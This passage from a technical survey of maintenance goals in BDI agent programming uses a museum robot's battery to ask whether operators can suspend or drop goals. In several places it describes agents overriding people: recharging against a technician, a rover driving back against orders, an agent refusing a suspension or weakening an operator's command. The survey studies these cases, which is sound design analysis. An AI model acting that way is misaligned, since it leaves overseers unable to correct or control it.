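- `tell` adds a belief with the sender as its source, and `untell` withdraws the sender as a source. If the curator has also told the robot `wants_charged`, the belief remains with the curator's name on it after the technician's `untell`. A guard that mentions only `wants_charged` would then still let the repair start. One that mentions `wants_charged[source(technician)]` would not.
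- `unachieve` asks the receiver to drop a goal. In the documentation's example, the goal it removes has the sender as its source. The robot adopts its charging goal by itself, so a programmer should check that the message works on that goal as well.
- `untellHow` asks the receiver to delete a plan. Deleting line 2 is the closest a technician can come to dropping the maintenance goal itself, and charging stops being automatic until someone puts the plan back.

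An annotation names the program that sent the message. If all the museum's staff use one control panel, every instruction has the panel as its source, and the robot cannot distinguish the technician from the curator. The annotation also doesn't give the sender any authority. A programmer has to write that authority into a trigger or a guard, whereas a commitment with a named creditor records who may release the agent.

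None of this helps a technician who simply carries the robot away. But it allows a combined procedure in which the technician sends a message before touching the cable. The program can then treat any fall in charge as deliberate while the message is in force, and repair any other fall.

### Reactive plans and goals that nobody wrote down

Many programmers would not use the maintenance pattern at all. They could get a robot to charge itself with one plan:

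`+battery_level(B) : B < 0.2 <- go(power_supply); plug_in.`

Bordini and colleagues criticize this kind of plan because the program does not represent the plan's purpose. They add that such a plan is hard to reuse. In their example, thirst triggers a plan for making tea, so the agent cannot use the plan when it wants tea for another reason, such as the arrival of a guest. Separating the goal from the event that prompts it would make the plan reusable and give the running intention a purpose that the program can look up.

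For the technician, the missing goal is a practical problem. Jason's drop commands find an intention by the goals in it. In the rules of Bordini and Hübner, the goals of an intention i are

agls(i) = {g : some plan in i has the trigger +!g}

A new battery reading triggers the one-line plan, so no intention contains a goal named `battery_charged` while the robot is driving to the charger. Asking the program to drop that goal therefore has no effect. The technician could have the robot drop all its intentions, but that would also end its patrol and any cleaning. The next reading, 18%, would then trigger the plan again unless someone had disabled it.

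Bordini and colleagues propose a plan model in which this situation cannot arise. A plan in their model is a tuple

⟨g, f_c, f_g, h, pr₁, …, prₙ⟩

where g is the goal that triggers the plan, f_c is the guard, and h is the body. The goal condition f_g ends the goal as soon as the agent's beliefs entail it. The remaining items are smaller plans and reactive rules that belong to this plan. A change in beliefs can trigger only a reactive rule, and a reactive rule can exist only inside a plan for some goal.

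When a belief changes, the interpreter searches the plans in the current intentions for matching rules. If it finds one whose guard holds, it places the rule's steps at the front of that intention. The robot carries them out and then resumes what it was doing. The programmer could therefore write a goal called `keep_charged` and put the low-battery rule inside it. The goal would exist at 60% charge as well as at 15%, and the technician could drop it at either point. Dropping it would also remove the rule, so later readings would not send the robot back to the charger.

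To use the model for maintenance, the programmer has to choose a goal condition that never becomes true. If the condition were "charge at or above 20%", the interpreter would end the goal immediately, because the condition already holds. In a negotiation example, Bordini and colleagues set the condition to "false" and end the goal with an explicit command. The plan body also needs something to keep it going, such as a wait, because in practice the interpreter removes a plan that has run out of steps.

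Under this model, the technician may also have to drop more than one goal. If the programmer puts a low-battery rule inside both the patrol goal and the cleaning goal, the interpreter applies the rule once for each. Dropping only the patrol goal leaves the cleaning goal's rule in force, and the robot still goes to charge. A robot with no current goals has no rules and will let its battery run flat. If the technician suspends a goal instead, as in option (c), the published algorithm doesn't specify whether a rule inside it can still respond.

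Bordini and colleagues built the model into the Jason and ASTRA platforms, named the results Jason(ER) and ASTRA(ER), and tested both on a negotiation task. In the Jason version, one agent announces a job, collects bids from eleven others for up to four seconds and awards a contract, with many negotiations running at once. The running time of Jason(ER) grew in proportion to the number of negotiations, and both new versions were faster than the originals.

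Jason(ER) was faster partly because it considered the reactions to bids only while the agent was collecting bids. Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that the speed-up may be specific to this application. The result supports the claim that the model is efficient enough to use, but the task had no maintenance goal or operator, so it provides no evidence on how well an operator can stop a repair.

In an example for ASTRA(ER), Bordini and colleagues fix some behavior permanently and leave the rest open to change. This works because the interpreter searches for plans inside an intention before it searches elsewhere, so a plan inside a goal always takes precedence over one outside it. If the museum robot's recharging procedure is inside `keep_charged`, nobody can override it by adding another plan to the robot's library. If the programmer leaves that procedure outside, someone can replace "drive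 to the charger" with "stop and call the technician", and the robot will still respond to a low battery.

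## The Mars rover semantics: repair triggered by the condition alone

A Jason programmer can suspend a repair, but has nothing to suspend between repairs. In the semantics that Harland and colleagues illustrate with a Mars rover, by contrast, a maintenance goal exists from the moment the agent adopts it, and commands to suspend, abort or drop it have a defined effect whether or not a repair is under way. However, the start of a repair depends only on the goal's condition, not on any command.

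A semantics of this kind is a set of rules for how a program's state may change from one step to the next. Harland and colleagues wrote theirs in CAN, an abstract agent language for specifying behavior that programmers could then implement in Jadex, JACK or a similar system. They also wrote a prototype in about 750 lines of Prolog and ran it on an invented working day for the rover Curiosity, with the rover represented only as a list of goals, rules and plans.

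### The battery goal in numbers

The rover's battery goal fills the six places in maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F) as follows.

| Argument | Value for the rover |
|---|---|
| κ (context condition) | The rover is online |
| C (maintenance condition) | Charge of at least 10% |
| R (recovery goal) | Reach 30% |
| P (preventive goal) | Reach 60% |
| S (success condition) | False, so the goal never ends by succeeding |
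| F (failure condition) | Battery failure |

Suppose the rover is at 45% charge and its next drive will use 38%. The charge is high enough now, but the agent predicts that it will end at 7%, so it adopts P, charges to 60%, and finishes the drive at 22%. If the agent fails to foresee the drain and the charge drops to 9%, it adopts R and charges to 30%. If another 38% drive is ahead, it then predicts a new violation, adopts P, and continues charging to 60%.

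An operator who wants the battery low may thus see the rover start charging at 45%, although the condition mentions only 10%.

If R or P succeeds, the agent goes back to monitoring. If either fails, or if somebody drops or aborts it, the agent drops the whole maintenance goal, even when P fails while the charge is still above 10%. Harland and colleagues suggest, as future work, trying R after P has failed and giving up only if R fails too. Dropping the goal after one failure is acceptable on the rover because emergency programming takes over when the battery goal has failed, and a museum robot would need a similar backup.

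### Five states and one exceptional rule

A maintenance goal is in one of five states:

- Pending: the agent has the goal but does not yet monitor the condition.
- Monitoring: the agent checks C and its predictions about C, and runs no plans for the goal. In an earlier version, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, called this state Waiting.
- Active: the agent is pursuing R or P.
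- Suspended: the agent has paused the goal and neither monitors nor repairs.
- Aborting: the agent is running clean-up steps and will then drop the goal.

CAN represents each goal as a record

⟨I, G, Rules, State, Plan⟩

with an identifier, a type, a set of rules, the current state and the current plan. Each rule is a pair ⟨c, A⟩. If the agent's beliefs entail the condition c, and the operation A is possible in the goal's current state, the agent performs A. For a battery goal with the identifier b, most of the rules look like this:

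- ⟨drop(b), drop⟩
- ⟨abort(b), abort⟩
- ⟨suspend(b), suspend⟩
- ⟨reactivate(b), reactivate⟩
- ⟨κ ∧ activate(b), activate⟩

An entry such as suspend(b) among the beliefs records a decision to suspend the goal, and the rule puts the decision into effect. The rule that starts a repair has no such entry. Writing π(¬C) for "the agent predicts that C will become false", it amounts to

⟨¬C ∨ (C ∧ π(¬C)), respond⟩

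"Respond" moves the goal from Monitoring to Active and starts R or P. Harland and colleagues left "respond" out of the recorded decisions on purpose, because the maintenance condition alone, not the agent's deliberation, determines when a repair starts. They say the same about "re-respond", which resumes an interrupted repair, although their formal rule for it requires an entry, rerespond(b), among the recorded decisions.

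An operator therefore cannot record "do not respond" and can prevent a repair only by taking the goal out of Monitoring. The rule is also level-triggered, so this agent, unlike the Jason robot, can start a repair at every check.

An order to suspend still takes precedence over driving, because the agent advances its plans only when no goal can change state. If suspend(b) and a reading below the threshold arrive together, both "respond" and "suspend" apply. Whichever the agent performs first, the goal is Suspended before the rover moves.

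In the invented day on Mars, the battery goal conflicts with an order from mission control to run a four-step experiment. In this version the battery condition is again 10%, but R and P are the same goal, charging to 100%.

| Stage | Experiment | Battery goal | Charging goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Active, steps 3 and 4 remain | Monitoring | None |
| 7 | Active | Active, after a predicted violation | None |
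| 8 | Suspended | Active | None |
| 10 to 13 | Suspended | Active, waiting | Adopted and carried out |
| 15 | Suspended | Monitoring | Dropped after success |
| 17 | Active, steps 3 and 4 remain | Monitoring | None |

The rover suspends the experiment without consulting anyone. The battery goal has the highest priority and the experiment has the lowest, and a rule in the experiment's record suspends it whenever the battery goal is Active. Mission control loses only some time, because the experiment resumes at its third step.

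### Driving back into communication range

The same rule can reverse an order outright. For example, if a mistaken command sequence takes the rover out of range of its lander, the rover drives back. Harland and colleagues count this as a benefit.

There is a good case for acting without permission here. A message to Mars and its reply take 8 to 42 minutes, and the antennas on Earth are available only a few times per sol (Martian day). Mission control can correct most mistakes by sending a new command, but this mistake cuts the link a correction would need. If the agent waited for approval before turning back, the approval could not reach it. The repair also returns control to the operators, unlike recharging a battery against a technician's wishes.

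The example has changed in retelling. Harland and colleagues credit it to Siebra, Tate and Lino (2004). *Planning and Representation of Joint Human-Agent Space Missions via Constraint-Based Models* describes a stored procedure, a prepared response that a rover can run at once while its planner deals with the underlying fault, but does not mention a maintenance goal. Sojourner, the first rover to operate on Mars, used something similar, for which Siebra and colleagues cite *Experiences with operations and autonomy of the Mars Pathfinder Microrover*, a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory by Mishkin, Morrison and colleagues (1998).

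Mission records suggest that a lack of communication, whatever its cause, triggered Sojourner's automatic response. According to NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover Command Dictionary*, the rover asked the lander for a new command sequence when it finished the previous one. Operators who wanted it to stay put could send an empty sequence. If that sequence arrived, it kept the rover idle and prevented a communications timeout that would have put it into a contingency mode.

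In the autumn of 1997 the lander stopped sending data. *Loaded Sequence* (Mishkin, 1997) records that the rover's contingency sequence triggered around noon, local time, on sol 86. With no instructions coming from the lander, the rover headed towards it, but other programmed instructions kept it from getting all the way there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pathfinder at the End of Its Road on Mars*. Driving closer could not help if the fault lay in the lander. For sol 97, NASA (1997) planned to switch the rover to a different contingency sequence to prevent any more driving for six sols. But Sojourner received its commands from the lander, so the order to stop had to go through the same lander that had stopped sending data.

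Operators may sometimes want the rover out of range. Suppose mission control sends it behind a ridge for an afternoon to reach an unusual rock. The commands and the rover's resulting beliefs could be identical to those produced by a mistaken sequence. With a reactive goal, the rover comes back as soon as it loses contact. A proactive goal is worse for the geologists, because the rover predicts the loss of contact and turns round before it reaches the rock.

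The semantics does offer a way to separate the two cases. Mission control can send suspend(r), where r is the goal of staying in range, along with the order to drive. An operator who only mistypes a distance will not have suspended r, so the rover is still protected against that mistake. That protection is lost if an operator deliberately suspends r and then gets the route wrong.

The order also has to include a way to resume the goal, since nobody can do so by radio while the rover is behind the ridge. Harland and colleagues let a suspended goal have a reconsideration condition, such as "after 16:00", but this only prompts the agent to reconsider the goal. If the agent decides to leave it suspended and has no other reason to return, the rover stays out of contact.

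### Clean-up, and an assistant that takes orders

In a companion article on achievement goals, Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, work through an example in which a person gives the orders. Alice wants to submit a paper to a conference and gives her software assistant the goal of supporting the submission. The assistant is modeled on CALO, a research project from which Apple's Siri evolved. It obtains a paper number from a company registry, follows her progress on the abstract and then asks her manager for clearance to publish. Alice later changes her mind several times:

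- She has more urgent work and tells the assistant to suspend the goal. It pauses and informs the manager that she no longer needs clearance.
- She returns to the paper and tells it to resume. Company rules require a new request, so the assistant sends one.
- She finds that she cannot travel to the conference and tells it to abort. The assistant cancels the request and notifies the registry that the paper number is obsolete.

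If the assistant had only dropped the goal, the manager might still be reviewing a paper that nobody intended to submit. Harland and colleagues point out that Jason and Jadex only drop the goal when a programmer aborts it. They also distinguish clean-up from undoing. The assistant cannot unsend a request, so it sends another message to compensate.

When an agent aborts a goal that has subgoals, the subgoals finish their clean-up before the parent goal does. When it suspends such a goal, it suspends the parent first, because pausing the parent may require aborting some of the subgoals.

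Clean-up could help the museum's technician. A robot that aborts a trip to the charger might first move to the wall, whereas one that drops the goal would stop where it is, perhaps in a doorway. But the rover semantics allows no operation on a goal in the Aborting state, so if a programmer has written "return to the charging bay" as the clean-up, no further command to that goal will stop the robot from going there.

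Clean-up also does not run for a goal in Monitoring, because no plan is under way. Suppose the programmer uses clean-up to notify the control room that the robot has stopped looking after its battery. The control room gets the message if the technician aborts the goal during a repair at 15%, but not at 60%, when the goal is in Monitoring.

### The battery test

For the museum robot, let C be a charge of at least 20%, and let both R and P charge the battery to 100%.

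Under (a), the technician unplugs the robot without a message, and the robot goes back to charge. It may do this even with the battery well above 20%, if it predicts that its next patrol will use too much charge. If the technician has switched off the chargers and the agent can find no plan for R, it drops R and then the battery goal. The old battery runs flat, as the technician wanted, but the new one will too, because the robot no longer has a goal to charge it.

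Under (b), a message that the battery should stay low changes neither the charge nor the prediction, so the robot charges anyway. In Jadex, a programmer could solve this with a context condition. Here, κ appears only in the rule that activates the goal by moving it from Pending to Monitoring, so a later change in κ has no effect.

Designers can, however, add rules to a particular goal, as Harland and colleagues did to rank the rover's goals. With the extra rule ⟨service_mode, suspend⟩, a message that sets service_mode suspends the battery goal at any charge, whether 60% or 15%. This makes the rule more dependable than the open-minded commitment in Jason. In Jadex, ending service mode resumes the goal, but here the technician must resume it, and if they forget, the museum's robot never charges itself.

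Option (c), suspending the goal directly, also works at any charge. The difficulty comes when the agent reconsiders the suspended goal, because it then has five options. Suppose the technician suspended the goal during a trip to the charger and the battery is at 15%.

| Option | Next state | What the robot does at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it suspended | Suspended | Does not charge |
| Reconsider | Pending | Does not charge until the agent activates the goal again |
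| Reactivate | Monitoring | Finds C false and goes to charge |
| Re-respond | Active | Resumes the trip to the charger |
| Abort | Aborting, then none | Runs any clean-up and gives up charging |

Reactivating and re-responding both undo the technician's work. Harland and colleagues say reactivation is meant for a goal whose condition holds, but their formal rule does not test the condition. Since "respond" is level-triggered (it applies for as long as the condition is violated), a robot that reactivates the goal at 15% starts a repair immediately.

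The published rules change a goal's state without deleting the belief that prompted the change. If suspend(b) is still in the belief base when the agent adds reactivate(b), then on a literal reading the goal alternates between Suspended and Monitoring forever. Plans advance only when no goal can change state, so all of the robot's plans would stall. The programmer therefore has to delete suspend(b) before resuming the goal.

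The technician might prefer to act on the charging goal alone. Suspending it is safe because the battery goal stays Active while it waits for charging to finish, and "respond" works only from Monitoring, so it cannot start a second attempt. But if the technician drops the charging goal, the agent drops the battery goal too. A technician who meant to cancel one trip will have switched off automatic charging altogether. This rule is hard to reconcile with what Harland and colleagues elsewhere present as an advantage over Jadex, the ability to abort a recovery goal independently of its maintenance goal.

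Under (d), the technician drops the battery goal, and the agent discards it along with any plans for it. How long the goal stays dropped depends on the rest of the program. In the invented example of Curiosity's day, a default command adopts and activates the battery goal at the start of each sol. If the museum's programmer copied that command, the robot would adopt the goal again the next morning, even if the technician hadn't finished.

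### Who may suspend a goal, and why the agent complies

Harland and colleagues include user intervention among the reasons for suspending a goal, alongside higher-priority goals and a lack of resources. This is partly why they separate suspension from the context condition that controls it in Jadex. But they do not specify who may intervene, or how a person's order becomes the entry suspend(b). The companion article also leaves aside when and why an agent should suspend a goal; Alice gives instructions and her assistant follows them.

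The entry suspend(b) also doesn't record who ordered the suspension. Harland and colleagues designed the rules so that a decision has the same consequences whatever the reason for it. A suspension ordered by the technician therefore works the same way as one the agent chose in order to finish a patrol, and the agent can end either through its own deliberation by adding reactivate(b). In Harland and colleagues' companion article, the agent reconsiders a suspended goal in light of current circumstances before resuming it. That makes sense for a conference paper, since the travel money may have run out, but it means that the robot's planning, rather than the technician, may determine when the service is over.

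Whether the agent complies depends on where the order enters the program. If a plan copies the technician's order straight into the beliefs as suspend(b), the agent has no decision to make, and the rules suspend the goal before any other plan advances. If the order instead goes to the agent's deliberation as one consideration among several, the agent weighs it against the robot's most important goal. In a longer version of the rover example, a night-time goal suspends the scientific work until dawn but leaves the battery goal running, because the battery is critical to the rover's health. An agent that applied the same ranking to the technician's request would probably refuse it.

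A cautious programmer could bypass deliberation for both suspension and reactivation. One plan would write suspend(b) whenever the technician asks, and only a message from the technician could lead to reactivate(b). The semantics permits this but does not require it.

### Checking whether an operator can keep the condition false

The Jadex example showed that timing determines whether a technician can keep the battery low by repeatedly moving the robot. In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) developed a logic that could settle this question for every possible sequence of moves. They did not apply it to operators, and their main example is a game in which agents compete to collect gold.

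The logic, BDI-ATLES, extends alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which treats a system as a game in which all agents move at once. In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group A can force φ to hold whatever the other agents do. For the technician this sets the bar too high, because "whatever the other agents do" includes moves that the robot's program would never select. Yadav and Sardina therefore write

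⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ

where ω gives some of the agents a library of plans and ϱ gives the same agents their goals. An agent with such an assignment makes only moves that one of its plans recommends for one of its unmet goals. If no plan applies, it does nothing. The technician's question then becomes

⟨⟨technician⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} □¬C

with ω containing the robot's charging plans and ϱ containing its goal C. The formula is true in a state if the technician has a strategy that keeps C false forever against every course of action open to the robot under its plans.

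The basic version of the logic covers achievement goals. For reactive maintenance goals, Yadav and Sardina make a goal reappear whenever it is violated. The robot's goals at any moment are then

{γ ∈ ϱ : γ is false in the current state}

As in the rover's "respond" rule, only the present condition counts, which makes the check faster. With achievement goals, the checking program has to track which goals each agent has already reached, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents and goals. With reactive maintenance goals, the current state contains all the information needed, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the formula.

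In a small invented example of the procedure, the robot needs two steps to restore C. It drives to the charger and docks, then it charges. The technician can carry the robot away, which cancels whatever the robot does in that step, but must then rest for two steps. The state (docked, 1) means that the robot is docked with a low battery and the technician has one step of rest left. The program starts with the set of all states in which C is false. In each round, it removes every state from which the technician cannot guarantee staying in the remaining set.

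| Round | States that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | (away, 0), (away, 1), (away, 2), (docked, 0), (docked, 1), (docked, 2) |
| 1 | (away, 0), (away, 1), (away, 2), (docked, 0) |
| 2 | (away, 0), (away, 1), (docked, 0) |
| 3 | (away, 0), (away, 1) |
| 4 | None |

Round 1 removes the states in which the robot is docked and the technician is resting, because the robot charges in the next step. Round 2 removes (away, 2) because it leads to (docked, 1). Round 3 removes (docked, 0), where the technician can still carry the robot away, but only to (away, 2). Every move from the last two states then leads to a removed state, so the technician cannot keep the battery low from any starting point.

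If the technician needs only one step of rest, the program removes (docked, 1) and then stops. From every other state with a low battery, the technician can keep the charge low indefinitely by moving the robot each time it docks.

The same method can compare acting on the world with acting on the goal. Taking C out of ϱ represents the technician dropping the robot's goal. The robot then stands still, and the battery stays low without any effort.

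Yadav and Sardina state that, in general, removing goals from an agent outside the group never reduces what the group can force. This seems to contradict their rule that an agent without goals does nothing. A technician who wants the battery charged can leave the job to a robot that has that goal, but not to one that has lost it. Running the check for each case is therefore safer than relying on the general result.

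The logic has other limits that matter for operators. It assumes that every agent can observe the whole state, so it cannot represent a faulty gauge, and that each plan consists of a single action. The formula sets the robot's goals at the outset, so a technician in the model cannot suspend a goal halfway through a repair. Yadav and Sardina do not model messages that give other agents new goals, which they leave to later work. They also cover only reactive maintenance, so the check does not apply to a robot that leaves for the charger because of a forecast.

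## Preventing a violation: forecasting experiments and lookahead in GOAL

Researchers have developed two ways for a proactive agent to prevent its condition from failing. In the first, a forecast that the condition will fail leads the agent to adopt a preventive goal, such as charging a robot before a long patrol. In the second, the agent works out where its possible actions would lead and rules out those that would break the condition, so the robot does not start the patrol. Both methods deal mainly with failures the agent would cause itself, rather than outside interventions such as a technician pulling the plug.

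### A forecast that starts a preventive goal

The semantics for the Mars rover takes the prediction as given. In *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) proposed computing it from a goal-plan tree, which lays out everything the agent could do to reach a goal. The goal branches into alternative plans, any one of which could achieve it, and each plan branches into subgoals that the agent must all achieve. The program derives summary information from the tree, meaning the effects that pursuing the goal will definitely have and those it may have. If a patrol has a short route that uses 10% of the battery and a long one that uses 15%, the robot will definitely use 10% and may use 15%.

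For a rover that has to visit several sites, Wu and colleagues describe the method roughly as follows:

1. The program takes the next site on its list.
2. It uses the summary information to estimate how much charge the visit will take.
3. It checks whether the maintenance condition would fail on the way.
4. If so, the rover recharges first and visits the site afterwards. If not, it sets off at once.

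In the reactive version, the rover makes no estimate. It drives until the condition fails, and then it has to go to the depot and recharge before doing anything else.

The forecast covers only the agent's own goals and plans, which make up the tree, so the program cannot predict the loss if a technician drains the battery. Wu and colleagues criticize the method for assuming that preventive measures do not interact with the agent's other intentions. For example, a trip to the depot may pass a site that the rover has to visit anyway, but the rover will make two trips if the program plans them separately.

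### Four methods on the same grid

Wu and colleagues compared two methods of their own with the reactive and proactive methods of Duff and colleagues, in a rover scenario from the same 2006 work. The rover starts at a depot in the center of a 20 × 20 grid. It has a battery of 40 units, uses one unit per move and has between 1 and 15 randomly chosen sites to visit. Each result is an average over 100 runs. All four methods reached every site, so Wu and colleagues ranked them by the battery power they used.

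| Rank, from least power used | Condition to maintain | How the program chooses what to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. PMCTS (proactive) | More charge than the trip back to the depot needs | Tree search over all current intentions |
| 2. RMCTS (reactive) | More than 20 units | Tree search over all current intentions |
| 3. PMG (proactive) | More charge than the trip back to the depot needs | Forecast before each visit |
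| 4. RMG (reactive) | More than 20 units | Returns to the depot when the condition fails |

The farthest corner of the grid is about 20 moves from the depot, so a rover that turns back at 20 units can get home from anywhere. This margin is wasteful near the depot. Suppose the rover is 6 moves out with 24 units left, and its next site is 8 moves further along the same line. Under the reactive condition, it turns back after 4 moves, drives 10 to the depot, recharges and drives 14 to the site, a total of 28 moves. Under the proactive condition, it drives straight to the site in 8 moves and arrives with 16 units, 2 more than it needs to get home.

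The two better methods use Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of actions it could take next, simulates random continuations from the promising ones and picks the action with the best results. In this experiment, it expanded the tree 100 times per decision and ran 10 simulations each time. The search can find steps that two intentions share and have the rover carry them out once for both.

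Reactive search used less power than the proactive forecast, so in this test planning the trips together mattered more than foreseeing the low battery. The comparison is little help in understanding interventions, because the charge changes only when the rover moves or recharges, and nobody unplugs the rover, carries it away or sends it a command.

Some of the scheduler's rules would still matter to an operator. In the reactive version, a violated condition makes the recovery plans available, but the rover does not have to use them, and the search may continue with other goals first. In the proactive version, recovery plans are always available. A rover with no other goals and no violated condition does nothing, since waiting is the best way to preserve the current state.

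Each maintenance goal also has an expiry time. Wu and colleagues follow Duff, Thangarajah and Harland (2014), in *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents*, in treating it as a goal to maintain a state for a period, and they write it as

⟨G_m, C_m, Pls, t⟩

with a name, a condition, a set of recovery plans and the time t after which the agent should drop it. A museum could set t to the start of a planned service. The technician would then not have to send any command, although a service that started early would still meet an active goal.

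### CAMP-BDI: foresight when the world changes

White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017), in *Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans*, tested foresight in an environment that changes independently of the agents' actions. Their system, CAMP-BDI, controls teams of trucks and support vehicles that deliver cargo while rain floods the roads, landslips block them and some places become too dangerous to enter. "Maintenance" here means keeping a plan workable rather than keeping one fixed condition true.

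For every activity, an agent has a record of what must be true beforehand, what the activity will change and how confident the agent can be of success, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before carrying out the next step of a plan, the program does the following:

1. It goes through the planned activities in order and adds the expected effects of each to a predicted state.
2. It flags an activity if the predicted state does not meet its preconditions, or if the confidence is below a set threshold.
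3. It sorts the flagged activities by priority, then by how soon they are due.
4. It takes them in turn and asks a planner for a repair. The planner may insert steps that restore the preconditions, or replace the activity with another way of getting the same result. If that fails, it replaces a larger part of the plan.
5. It stops after the first successful repair, because the changed plan may have made the other flags obsolete.

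In one example, a truck is on its way from A to M when the last road, from F to M, floods. A truck that reacts only to failure drives to F, gets stuck and has to backtrack. A truck using CAMP-BDI changes its route earlier because, once the program learns of the flood, it works out how the rest of the plan will be affected. The program doesn't forecast the flood itself.

White and colleagues compared CAMP-BDI with reactive replanning, in which agents make a new plan after an activity fails, and with agents that could not recover. They ran each system ten times with 100 deliveries per run. A failed activity could damage the vehicle or destroy the cargo, and they varied the probability of such damage from 20% to 80%.

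| | Deliveries completed at 20% | Deliveries completed at 80% | Planner calls per delivery at 20% | Planner calls per delivery at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMP-BDI | about 95% | about 95% | 9.9 | 11.0 |
| Reactive replanning | 61.9% | 26.6% | 5.6 | 19.9 |
| No recovery | 19.5% | 8.6% | – | – |

The advantage is large, but it comes from a setting in which failures have serious consequences. At the lowest damage rate, CAMP-BDI needed almost twice as many planner calls per delivery as replanning did. Its programmers also had to specify in advance which conditions make an activity risky. White and colleagues expect that agents will always need some reactive recovery too, for failures nobody could predict.

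The outside changes in this experiment are all hazards, not deliberate human acts. In another of their examples, a truck's route includes a blocked road, and the repaired plan has a bulldozer clear it. Suppose a road crew has instead closed that road to inspect a bridge. If the program represents the closure in the same way as a landslip, the repaired plan may send a bulldozer to remove the barrier.

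With CAMP-BDI, the crew could change the "maintenance policies" while the system is running and switch maintenance off for particular activities. The rover in Wu and colleagues' test lacks this remedy. Lowering the confidence threshold would not be enough, because failed preconditions trigger a repair whatever the threshold is. An operator should also check which way the threshold works. By the rule in step 2, a lower threshold means fewer repairs, but in one passage White and colleagues recommend lower thresholds to get more repairs.

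### Lookahead: ruling out the agent's own actions

GOAL is an agent language in which the programmer states when each action is allowed and the program chooses among the allowed ones. A maintenance goal can narrow that choice. In 2007, Koen Hindriks and Birna van Riemsdijk proposed a mechanism of this kind, which White and colleagues describe as a limited lookahead that stops the agent from choosing a course that would violate the goal. In outline:

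1. The program lists the actions that are allowed now.
2. For each action, it works out the resulting state and the states that further actions could lead to, up to a fixed number of steps.
3. It discards an action if it cannot find a way to continue without breaking the condition.
4. It chooses among the remaining actions as it normally would.

The number of lookahead steps matters. In this invented example, the museum robot has 30% charge and must stay at or above 20%. Sweeping the hall uses 8%, driving to the charger uses 5%, and standing still does not count as an action.

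| First action | Charge afterwards | What the robot can do next | One-step lookahead | Two-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the hall | 22% | Sweeping again leaves 14%, driving to the charger leaves 17% | Allows it | Rules it out |
| Drive to the charger | 25% | Charge | Allows it | Allows it |

With one-step lookahead, the robot may sweep the hall and end up with 22% charge, where every action would break the condition. It is then stuck a short drive from the charger, because even that drive would take the charge below 20%.

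When every way of pursuing the agent's achievement goals would break the maintenance condition, the GOAL proposal revises those goals and keeps the maintenance goal. According to White and colleagues, the agent relaxes its goals until another plan becomes acceptable. A robot at 30% charge that cannot sweep the whole hall might sweep only the part near the charger. At 22% this doesn't help, because even the shortest useful trip is too long.

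White and colleagues object that some goals, such as safety duties, can't be relaxed. An ambulance robot that lacks the charge for a full trip to the hospital cannot settle for half the distance. They also point out that the proposal treats plans as fixed, so the agent can accept or reject a plan but, unlike CAMP-BDI, can't repair it.

Revising the achievement goals can keep an agent from carrying out an operator's order. Suppose the technician tells the robot to "drive around until the battery is flat", and the program adopts this as an achievement goal. Every way of carrying out the order breaks the maintenance condition, so by the rule above the agent has to weaken the order or give it up. The agent has then declined an intervention rather than reversed one, though the technician may find this equally unhelpful.

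### Conditions that are guarded but not restored

Lookahead keeps a condition true by avoiding certain actions, and it has no recovery goal for use after a violation. Several agent systems have goals like this. In JACK, as noted earlier, the goal that guards a state simply disappears once something violates it. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the earliest BDI systems, offered programmers a choice. Yao, Alechina and Logan, in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, describe its two forms of "preserve", which both attach a condition φ to a task e:

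- Passive preserve: the agent works on e while monitoring φ. If φ becomes false, it aborts e.
- Active preserve: if φ becomes false, the agent suspends e and tries to make φ true again. It aborts e only if that attempt fails.

JACK's goal behaves like the passive form of the PRS preserve construct. For the battery test, suppose the museum robot is sweeping the hall on condition that its charge stays at or above 20%, and the technician drains the battery to 15%. With passive preserve, the robot stops sweeping and does not recharge. With active preserve, it pauses sweeping to recharge, undoing the technician's change, and then finishes the floor.

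Yao and colleagues build guarded conditions into what they call temporally extended goals, which combine a state to reach with a condition to keep true on the way. One example is travelling to a location without exceeding a gradient of 5%. They write such a goal as ψ U φ, meaning "keep ψ true until φ is true", and use G ψ for "keep ψ true throughout". The agent has no separate plans for the guarded condition, which only restricts how the agent carries out its other plans.

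To follow a goal's progress, the program uses a small state machine. For "reach the east wing while the charge is at least 20%", it would have three states:

- Under way: the robot has not arrived and the charge has stayed high enough.
- Arrived: the program receives a reward, and the goal ends.
- Violated: the charge has fallen too low. The program receives a penalty, and the goal ends along with its plans and subgoals.

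An infinite penalty makes the condition a strict requirement, while a smaller one can make it a preference. The machine responds to the event regardless of its cause, so the goal ends whether a technician drains the battery or a robot drives too far.

Yao and colleagues tested their approach with another version of the rover scenario. The grid was 21 × 21 cells with 10 holes, and the rover had a battery of 50 units and a goal to recharge once. It had to carry out between 8 and 15 soil experiments without falling into a hole or running flat. Averaged over 50 runs, it completed every experiment when there were 11 or fewer, and 14.5 when there were 15. A single fall or empty battery would have made the average score minus infinity, so the rover never broke either condition. Nobody interfered with the rover, so the test measures how well it avoids its own mistakes.

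In *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011) go further and assume that a maintained condition never fails. They translate complex goals into two basic ones, A(φ) for "achieve φ" and M(φ, τ) for "maintain φ until τ", and cite lookahead as a reason to think perfect maintenance realistic.

Their own example fits the assumption poorly. A software assistant books a meeting and should then make sure the participants stay available until it takes place. If a key participant drops out, Dastani and colleagues want the assistant to negotiate a new time. Lookahead can keep the assistant from double-booking someone, but it can't prevent a participant from accepting another appointment.

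When that happens, the condition in M is false, although the design assumes it cannot be. Under the general rules, the program discarded the original complex goal when it adopted M, so nothing can start a new negotiation unless the programmer adds a reactive goal to do so. The participant's decision stands only because the program has no rule for reversing it.

### The battery test

The technician's four options have different results for a robot that forecasts and one that only looks ahead.

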